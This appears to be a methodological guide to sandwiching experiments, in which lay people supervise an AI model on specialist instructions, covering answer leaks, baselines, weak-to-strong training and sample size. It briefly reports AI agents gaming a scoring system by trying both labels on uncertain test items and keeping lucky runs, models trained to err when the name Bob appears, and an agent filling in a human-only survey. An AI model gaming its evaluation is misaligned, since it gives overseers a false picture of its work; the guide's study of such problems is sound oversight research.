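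Recchia and colleagues reworded published questions so that a web search would not find them. This works less well for instructions, because the experiment tests their wording and a small change can alter the meaning. Experts should write new instructions instead, and the researchers should search the web for each one before using it.

New items are not enough if supervisors can browse freely. Anyone who searches for "mutual indemnity offshore" will find specialists' explanations, and the rules of sandwiching forbid consulting what experts have written. Supervisors should therefore work without the web, and the model's own search function should be off too, or it will fetch the same articles for them. If a design does allow searching, it can be monitored as Villavicencio and colleagues did, by building a search panel into the task page and logging each search and each click on a link.

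### Supervisors who use other AI systems

A supervisor who secretly pastes the instruction into a different chatbot may get the right answer from it, and her score will then reflect that chatbot's ability. Secret use also distorts the baseline. Suppose lay people working alone interpret 10 per cent of the items correctly, but a fifth of them secretly use a model that gets half of the items right. Their average rises to 18 per cent, so a method that brings supervisors to 50 per cent appears to add 32 points instead of 40.

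*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use by control groups and participants influencing one another among the main threats to such experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, notes that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours and that search engines increasingly show AI-written text to people who didn't ask for it. Zhang and colleagues had the control group use Google's plain "Web" results to avoid its AI summaries.

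The rate of secret AI use depends heavily on where researchers recruit. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and they collected the data in the summer of 2025, so current rates may differ.

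They also tried to stop participants from using AI. On Prolific, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none when they asked people to agree not to use it, but the change was too small to show that the request worked. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The people they flagged tended to take longer than the others, so fast completion was not a useful warning sign.

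AI agents that operate a web browser could make copying and pasting unnecessary. Xu and Malkin found no sign of such agents among their participants, but they tested three themselves in February 2026. When the survey asked for human answers only, Gemini's and Claude's agents refused every time. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts, each time choosing the option saying it could not promise to avoid AI. Agents released since then may behave differently.

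A sandwiching experiment lasts longer than a survey and pays more, so researchers can ask for stronger safeguards. Recchia and colleagues banned generative AI in their second study and had participants record their screens. Zhang and colleagues logged every query on their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. However, most of the people on their written tasks were staff who worked in person for hourly pay. These staff got no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat. Hourly pay seems sensible, since the bonus in Recchia and colleagues' first study made no detectable difference to accuracy.

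Supervisors will paste text from the model they are supposed to use, so pasting alone is not suspicious. A passage in the finished clause is suspicious if the supervisor did not type it and it appears in neither the documents nor the logged conversation. Researchers should also check that the same person does all the work. The rules of Recchia and colleagues' second study allowed substitutes, and at least one participant passed the task to someone else. In an intent study, a substitute would not have gone through the screening.

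### Simulated supervisors and trained models

Researchers who simulate a lay supervisor must keep the intended answer out of the simulator's instructions. Zhou and colleagues did not need to do this because their simulated user was supposed to know the purpose. The usual check on a simulator, measuring its agreement with human annotators, will not reveal whether the answer has leaked. For their training runs, Zhou and colleagues built another simulated user that agreed with human annotators 70.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the original did. But the annotators had also read the hidden document, so closer agreement with them does not make a simulator more like someone who hasn't read it.

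A simulated supervisor should receive only what a real one would, plus the lay reading it is meant to start from. If the simulator uses a phrase from the intended answer before the other model has mentioned it, the answer may have leaked. Researchers can also check for leaks by replacing the other model's replies with irrelevant text. If the simulator still arrives at the specialist meaning, it did not get that meaning from the other model.

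The intended answers can also leak through the model under supervision. The model may learn about indemnities from law books, but it should not have seen the test items or learned from experts' corrections in the field. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web, so the model already had some training for the task. They also described the version that received five worked examples as artificially strong, because experts had supplied the answers to those examples.

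Newly written items guard against memorisation. To check for it, researchers can give the model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Every pilot run sends the items to the company that hosts the model, so researchers should use an account whose data the provider has agreed not to train on.

Outside researchers can do little about expert feedback already used to train a model. If a developer paid lawyers to correct the model's drafts, the model has already learned some of the lawyers' judgement, and only the developer can say how much. Selecting items that the model still misreads helps a little, because the lawyers' feedback was not enough to teach it to read those correctly. But success with such a model is weaker evidence about fields where no expert is available to give feedback.

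### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

In the outer loop of the sandwiching protocol, the team revises its method after seeing the experts' scores, so the answers can leak into the method even if nobody on the team reads them.

Part of the apparent improvement is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its guidance for supervisors, scores each on 100 items, and all 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60 per cent. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of

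√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the best version will score around 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 = 69 per cent. The team would report a nine-point improvement that does not exist. The table shows the best version's expected score for different numbers of versions and items.

| Equally good versions tried | Best score on 100 items | Best score on 400 items |
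|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| 5 | 65.7 | 62.8 |
| 10 | 67.5 | 63.8 |
| 20 | 69.1 | 64.6 |

These figures assume that the scores are independent. If every version is tested on the same items, a batch of hard items lowers all the scores together, and the best one stands out less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best of 20 looks about 6.5 points better than it is, instead of 9.

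Testing the chosen version on fresh items would expose this kind of luck, but it might not expose what the team has learned from the experts. If supervisors keep failing on indemnities, a researcher might add a line to the guidance: "Ask who pays when the other side is at fault." Supervisors will then do better on new indemnity items too. But the team knew to add that line because of the experts' scores, which it would not have in a field without experts.

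The team can learn far more about the intended answers from item-by-item feedback than from one overall percentage. If each item has two possible readings and the experts mark every response right or wrong, the team can work out all the intended answers from a single round of scoring. During development, the experts should therefore report only the overall percentage, and the team should ask for it rarely.

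### Sealing the final items

The main protection is a final set of items that nobody on the development team sees and the experts score once. Bowman and colleagues had no such set. They had piloted the task among themselves and discussed it at length with participants, so they used each dataset's development questions and left the official test questions unread.

Researchers should divide the items by convention instead of at random. If indemnity clauses appear in both sets, the line about who pays will carry over. A stricter test would use a final set from a different field, such as medical notes for a method developed on contracts. Success there would be unlikely to come from what the team had learned about contracts from the experts' scores.

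If the team publishes the cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, it should first add a long string of random characters to the answer file, then fingerprint the whole file. Otherwise, someone who knows the two possible readings of an item could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. The fingerprint proves only that nobody altered the file, so the team should also limit who can read it. One person who neither develops the method nor deals with supervisors should hold the answers and pass outputs to the scorers.

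The same person should keep a log of every request for scores, with the date, the version of the method, the items and the result. Readers can then see how many attempts came before the one in the paper and judge how much of the method's reported advantage might be luck. It also helps to disclose changes made during a study. Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and the pay partway through their second study and reported the results from before and after the change both separately and together.

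If the final score is disappointing, the team still has to report it. The team can revise the method and try again, but only with a new sealed set, because it has learned something from the old one.

### A test for leaks

Researchers can test the supervisors' materials on new lay people who never use the model. One group sees what a supervisor sees, including the guidance, the instruction and the documents, and writes down what they think the expert wanted. A second group does the same with only the instruction. If the first group finds the intended answer much more often, something in the additional materials is helping them.

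The test can also identify individual items whose answer is too apparent. Suppose people who see only the instruction find the intended answer 10 per cent of the time, and 20 people attempt each item with the full materials. If the materials don't reveal the answer, about two should succeed. If the team flags every item on which six or more succeed, it will flag about 1 per cent of sound items and 98 per cent of items whose answer is apparent to half of all readers. For 100 items this takes 2,000 guesses, or 80 people answering 25 items each.

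An item can be flagged even if it contains no improper hint. Every item needs a fair clue to its meaning, such as the insurance schedule in the drilling contract, and some lay people may understand the clue without help. Such an item still can't be used to test supervision, because a supervisor could succeed on it without the model's help. The experts can make the clue less explicit, but then the recovery panel has to confirm that other specialists can still find the meaning, and new lay people have to take the test.

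Studies that offer a choice between two readings of an instruction also need a check in which people see the readings without the instruction and guess which one an expert marked as correct. Over 200 trials, random guessing should be right between 43 and 57 per cent of the time. A higher score suggests that the wording of the readings gives the answer away.

Repeating the test each time the team revises its guidance can also reveal whether answers are gradually leaking into it. If people who read the tenth version do better than people who read the first, and neither group has used the model, the guidance has begun to teach the answers. The test covers only written materials. It cannot detect a staff member who gives away answers in conversation or a supervisor who uses a second chatbot on a phone, so the team still needs the message records and query logs.

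## Comparison conditions, measures and sample size, with a worked example

Suppose lay supervisors working with a model produce what the experts wanted on half the instructions. To judge that result, researchers need to compare it with the success rates of the supervisors alone, the model alone, and experts in the supervisors' place. They also need enough supervisors and instructions to tell a real difference from chance.

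### The conditions

Each condition in the table deals with a different explanation for a good or bad result.

| Condition | What produces the answer | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided supervisors | Lay people with only the instruction and documents | Lay people could do the task anyway |
| Model alone | The model, with the best standard prompt | The model needed only a better prompt |
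| Always deferring | The model's first answer in each supervisor's session | Supervisors just passed on what the model gave them |
| Supervisors with the model | Lay people using the method under test | This is the result to explain |
| Model trained on lay labels | A copy trained on lay people's judgements, working alone | The benefit disappears when the supervisor leaves |
| Model trained on expert labels | An identical copy trained on experts' judgements | The model or the training was at fault, and not the lay labels |

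Researchers should randomly assign people to the unaided and assisted conditions, and give both groups the same documents, time and hourly pay. Otherwise, the assisted group might do better only because it worked for longer. In the model-only condition, the prompt should include the sentence telling the model to read the instruction as a specialist in the field would. A trained supervisor is unnecessary if that sentence works as well.

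Always deferring to the model can produce a different score from using the model alone, because a model can answer the same instruction differently on different occasions. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, GPT-3.5 sometimes argued for the right answer in conversation after getting the question wrong beforehand. Participants who then agreed with it looked as though they had corrected it. To avoid this, the software can submit the unaltered instruction in the background at the start of each session and save the answer without showing it to anyone. The score of these saved answers is the deference baseline.

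This baseline can be hard to beat. In the same study, participants who only questioned the assistant did significantly worse than if they had accepted its direct answers, and those who first read arguments for both sides roughly matched the baseline.

The interactive conditions also need their own expert ceiling. A few specialists who did not write the instructions should supervise the same model through the same chat window. If they score only 55 per cent, a lay score of 50 per cent is close to the best the setup allows.

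### Teams and trained models

When a supervisor works with a model, the score measures their performance as a team. She may contribute her own knowledge or catch a mistake, but without her, the model will misread "negative findings" as often as before. To find out what a model learns from lay supervision, researchers have to train a copy on lay people's judgements and test it alone on new instructions. A first study that keeps the model fixed can omit both trained conditions, but its results will apply only to the team.

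The trained conditions follow the design of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who used a small language model in place of human supervisors in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained one copy of a much larger model on those labels and another on the correct answers. The first copy consistently outperformed the small model but usually fell well short of the second.

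In a study of intent, lay people and experts would judge the same drafts, and researchers would train one copy of a model on each group's judgements. Both copies should have the same number of judgements and the same training settings, so that only the source of the judgements differs. The test should use conventions that appear in neither copy's training data.

Lay labels can be useful even when many are wrong. On one dataset of crowdworkers' labels, *REALM* (2026) reports 93.5 per cent accuracy for a model trained with a method that estimates each worker's reliability, compared with 96.3 per cent for a model trained on correct labels. Half the workers had agreed with the correct labels barely more often than chance. But such a method works only if some workers are right, and on a divergent item nearly all lay people make the same mistake. Initial experiments by Burns and colleagues also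 suggest that a strong model does better when its supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, whereas the rule that "negative" means bad is very easy to imitate.

Researchers should also train a copy of the model without any human labels, because training may bring out abilities the model already has, whoever supplies the labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models label examples themselves, searching for labels that did not contradict each other and that the model could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. For judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

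In another test, five human annotators and a model judged which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60 per cent of the time. The model was right about 80 per cent of the time with either correct labels or its own, but it did not reach that accuracy when given the annotators' labels as examples. If a model trained by lay people does no better than a copy trained on its own labels, the lay people have probably taught it nothing.

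The method failed when the right answer was a private preference. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the model's own labels were no better than random guesses. A settled medical usage is more like mathematical correctness, because the model's training data probably covers it. A copy without human labels might therefore do surprisingly well in a study of conventions.

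### Keeping the expert-trained copy apart

The expert-trained copy contains some of the experts' judgement, so researchers must keep it separate from the other conditions. The person who holds the sealed answers should train it. Nobody else should see its outputs, training records or scores until the lay-trained copy is final. Lay supervisors should never talk to it, and the team should not use its drafts as examples in their guidance.

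The same rule applies to deciding when to stop training the lay copy. As training continues, a model can start to repeat its supervisor's mistakes, so an earlier version may be better than the last one. Burns and colleagues tried choosing the best version by looking at the correct answers, which they call cheating. Doing so increased the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies, and by 15 on language tasks. A team can legitimately choose a version by its agreement with lay labels kept out of training.

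### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered as the share of the distance between the weak supervisor's score and the expert ceiling that weak supervision achieves. With lay people as the weak supervisors, it is

performance gap recovered = (lay-trained − unaided) / (expert-trained − unaided)

Suppose a study has 200 instructions. Experts accept 45 per cent of the work that unaided lay people produce, 63 per cent of the lay-trained copy's work and 85 per cent of the expert-trained copy's work. Then

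(63 − 45) / (85 − 45) = 18 / 40 = 0.45

A value of 1 means lay labels worked as well as expert labels, and 0 means the trained model did no better than the lay people. A negative value means it did worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports negative values in 11 of 19 tests on corrupted images. Tests on new conventions also depart from the training data, so a negative result is a real possibility.

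When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of GPT-2's level, they typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, but usually only about a tenth when the task was to predict which reply people would prefer. Predicting preferences is closer to working out what somebody wanted, so 0.45 would be a respectable result. Adding a training term that let GPT-4 disagree confidently with its labels raised recovery on language tasks to nearly 80 per cent, so the measure depends on the training method as well as the labels.

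Zhou and colleagues propose judging a method by the remaining gap between lay and expert supervision, which is 22 points in the worked example. If unaided lay people had scored 62 instead of 45, the gap would still be 22 points, but the lay-trained copy would have scored only one point higher than they did. The performance gap recovered would fall to 0.04.

The formula ignores how well the model did before training. If the untrained model scored 60, lay labels added only 3 points, and most of the apparent recovery was there from the start. Using the untrained model's score as the lower limit gives

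(63 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.12

Researchers should report both figures. The first compares the trained model with its supervisors, and the second measures what the supervisors taught it.

### Small gaps and leaks

The ratio becomes unstable when the upper and lower scores are close. If each of the three scores in the worked example has an independent standard error of 3 points, the ratio of 0.45 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.63. With a gap of 10 points instead of 40, the same errors would widen the interval to about −0.27 to 1.17, too wide to be useful.

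Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report an extreme case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They then tested whether simple classifiers could recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity. On one dataset, the upper and lower scores were both 0.64 after rounding, and recovery values ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 across classifiers. If the lower score exceeds the upper one, the ratio has no sensible meaning, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid. Readers should always be able to see the three scores.

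A modest leak can also change the ratio a good deal. Suppose the experts' answers to a random tenth of the items leak into the lay-trained copy, which then gets all of those items right. Its score becomes

0.9 × 63 + 0.1 × 100 = 66.7

and the performance gap recovered rises from 0.45 to 21.7 / 40 = 0.54. If the leaked items were all ones that the copy would have got wrong, its score would rise to 73 and the ratio to 0.70.

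Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, saw this kind of leak when they had AI agents look for better training methods. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this by trying both possible labels on the test items they were least sure of and keeping whichever raised the score. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

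Some of the progress was real, because the best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets that the agents had not used to develop it. When the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods in Anthropic's production training, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

A suspiciously good result also calls for a direct search for leaks. When training on a model's own labels matched training on correct ones, Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspected they had accidentally used the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on other datasets, ran it from a new file that contained no labels, and had one author reproduce it independently with different code and a different model.

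### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose 60 of the 200 instructions are divergent. A model that always follows the lay reading gets all 140 ordinary instructions right and all 60 divergent ones wrong, so it scores 70 per cent. A second model does what the author meant 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of instruction, so it gets 98 ordinary and 42 divergent ones right and also scores 70 per cent. The second model's ability to recover a specialist's meaning shows only on the divergent items, where it gets 42 right and the first model gets none. On the ordinary items alone it would look worse, with 98 right against 140.

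The performance gap recovered has the same weakness. The table gives the number of correct items for each of the scores of 45, 63 and 85 per cent, and includes two possible versions of the lay-trained copy.

| | Ordinary items (of 140) | Divergent items (of 60) | All items (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided lay people | 90 | 0 | 90 (45%) |
| Lay-trained copy, version A | 126 | 0 | 126 (63%) |
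| Lay-trained copy, version B | 96 | 30 | 126 (63%) |
| Expert-trained copy | 126 | 44 | 170 (85%) |

Both versions recover 0.45 of the gap overall. Version A drafts better than lay people but has learned nothing about what specialists mean, and it recovers none of the gap on divergent items. Version B recovers 30 / 44 = 0.68 of the gap on those items. Researchers who reported only the overall figure would miss this difference.

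The main score should therefore cover only divergent items. Mallen and colleagues did the same in some of their main tests, scoring only examples where the correct answer and Bob's answer differed. A perfect score then meant that a classifier tracked the truth, and zero meant that it tracked Bob's mistakes.

When a draft for a divergent item is wrong, it may follow the lay reading or fail in some other way, such as by covering only half of the notes. Counting these separately shows whether a trained model is copying its supervisors' misreading. Burns and colleagues similarly measured how often the large model agreed with its supervisor on examples the supervisor had labelled wrongly. Larger models agreed with these errors less often, although they had been trained to imitate them. Burns and colleagues caution that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's.

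Researchers should still report the ordinary items as a separate score. Version B gets 30 fewer of them right than version A, perhaps because its supervisors grew suspicious of plain wording and taught it to look for hidden meanings everywhere. That habit would make it less useful to a doctor who asks for "the patient's current medications" and means exactly that.

### Scoring reasons as well as verdicts

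Experts have to score the final work, because supervisors can become more satisfied while judging less accurately, as the students did in the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

A supervisor can reach a correct verdict without understanding the instruction. Suppose a doctor wanted the signs that were absent, but the model lists the patient's worrying results, and the supervisor rejects the list. If she explains that mistake, she has understood the instruction. If she rejects the list because it is too long, her verdict is right by luck, and a shorter list of worrying results would satisfy her. A supervisor who rejects half of all drafts for their length will reject about half of those that misinterpret the instruction.

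In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues scored verdicts and reasons separately. One of their tasks was to decide whether an argument about a computer program was sound and, if not, to explain the flaw. The best model's verdicts scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, but it identified the flaw that experts had found in only 77 per cent of the unsound arguments. In a harder set, every argument reached the right conclusion about the program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40 per cent of these arguments, and human experts found it in only 26 per cent.

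The low human score suggests that experts often describe the same problem differently or notice different ones. A study of intent can reduce this difficulty by asking scorers only whether the supervisor's reason for each rejection identifies the difference between the lay reading and the intended answer. The researchers can report how many misread drafts supervisors rejected and how many of those rejections identified that difference. They should also report how many sound drafts supervisors rejected.

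### How many supervisors

Forty supervisors who each complete 20 items produce 800 judgements, but these are not 800 independent pieces of evidence. A careful supervisor tends to do well on many items and a careless one badly on many. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect, which is the factor by which this repetition inflates the variance of the average, is

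1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The 800 judgements are then worth about 800 / 2.9 = 276 independent ones. With a score near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 5.9 percentage points either way, compared with 3.5 if all 800 are wrongly treated as independent.

Adding supervisors helps more than giving each one more work.

| Supervisors | Items each | Judgements | Design effect | Effective judgements |
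|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 4.9 | 163 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 2.9 | 276 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 1.9 | 421 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 4.9 | 327 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 2.9 | 552 |

However many items they complete, 40 supervisors can never provide more than 40 / 0.1 = 400 effective judgements.

Two groups of 40 supervisors, each completing 20 divergent items, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points. If only six of the 20 items are divergent, each group provides 240 judgements on divergent items, statistically equivalent to 160 independent ones, and the detectable difference grows to about 16 points. A study that mixes in ordinary instructions therefore needs more items per person or more people to detect the same difference.

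The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot should check, because the correlation can differ between conditions. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, the accuracy of people who saw GPT-4's answers had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 6 points over 48 questions, so there was no sign that some people were consistently better, as expected if most of them followed the model. The ten people who worked without AI had a standard deviation of 12 points, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.05. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference suggests that unaided supervisors can vary more than assisted ones.

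That study set its sample size by simulation, which estimated that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of four questions, or about 8 percentage points. Simulation also suits an intent study because it can account for differences between people and between items, and for supervisors seeing overlapping sets of items.

### Why items also count as a sample

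Researchers run such an experiment to learn how lay people would do on specialist instructions in general, not just on the 60 in the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. Another draw might have been easier or harder, and recruiting more supervisors does not reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose the share of supervisors who succeed varies between items with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 60 items, the margin of error would be about 6.3 points even with an unlimited number of supervisors. With 40 supervisors doing 20 items each, including this variation between items raises the margin from 5.9 points to about 8.5.

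In *Confirmation bias*, the probability that participants gave to the right answer varied far more between questions than between participants. The estimates imply that a typical participant who gave the right answer a probability of 75 per cent on an average question would give it about 56 per cent on a question one standard deviation harder. A participant one standard deviation below average would give it about 69 per cent on the average question.

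The researchers accounted for both with a mixed model, a regression that separately estimates the variation among people and among questions. In their first study, where each person answered only four questions, some of these models failed to produce stable estimates, so they also reported simpler models. A team can find such problems before running a study by fitting its planned model to simulated data.

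Related items provide less information than unrelated ones. Three clauses from the same drilling contract may all depend on the supervisor noticing that the work is offshore. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. An intent study should group its items by convention and by document in the same way, and report how many conventions and documents it has.

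Comparing conditions on the same items removes some of the uncertainty, because a hard item lowers every condition's score. Researchers should calculate the difference on each item and then average the differences. If two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the average difference under Miller's formula, although the example in Miller's paper gives a reduction of a third because of an arithmetic slip. Uncertainty remains if a method helps on some items and hurts on others.

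A trained copy can answer each item several times, which makes its score steadier. Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, two answers per item reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. The extra answers do not count as extra items. Researchers should also train several copies from different random starting points and report their average, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run.

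The six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent level would be 54 per cent. Researchers should name their main comparisons in advance, such as assisted supervisors against the deference baseline. For the rest, they can use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 15 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.003. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every pair of models.

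### Results with more than one explanation

The table lists results that a sandwiching study might report, an artefact that could produce each one, and a way to check.

| Result | Possible artefact | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted supervisors beat both unaided people and the model | They answered what they knew and deferred on the rest | Score only divergent items that the supervisor misread before seeing any output |
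| Assisted supervisors beat the model's earlier answers | The model happened to answer better during the sessions | Compare with its first answer in each session |
| The lay-trained copy almost matches the expert-trained one | The model needed no human labels, or expert answers leaked | Train a copy on its own labels, then retest on sealed items |
| The expert-trained copy is barely better than the lay-trained one | The expert labels contain mistakes, or training failed | Recheck the labels, then spell out the meaning and see whether the model succeeds |
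| Overall accuracy is high | Most items are ordinary | Report divergent items separately |
| The performance gap recovered is above 1 or far below 0 | The upper and lower scores are nearly equal | Report all three scores and a confidence interval |
| Each new version of the method scores higher | The team kept lucky versions or learned from the experts' scores | Test once on new conventions |
| Lay approval rises after training | The outputs became more convincing | Have blinded experts score them |
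| Supervisors reject most misread drafts | They reject many sound drafts too, or have irrelevant reasons | Count false rejections and score the reasons |
| A small difference is statistically significant | The analysis treated repeated judgements as independent | Account for both people and items |
| Two methods score the same | The study was too small, or neither method had room to improve on the model | Check the confidence interval and the expert ceiling |

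### Questions to ask of a published study

A reader can judge most studies of this kind by looking for the answers to a few questions:

- Who decided what each instruction meant, and could other experts recover that meaning from the same documents?
- How did the researchers establish that the supervisors lacked the specialist knowledge?
- How many items were divergent, and what were the scores on those items alone?
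- Did supervisors do better than they would have by accepting the model's first answer every time?
- Did experts supervise or train the same model under the same conditions?
- If the study trained a model, how well did it do before training, and how well did a copy do without human labels?
- How many versions of the method did the team try, and did anyone see the final items before the last test?
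- Does the margin of error account for differences between both supervisors and items?
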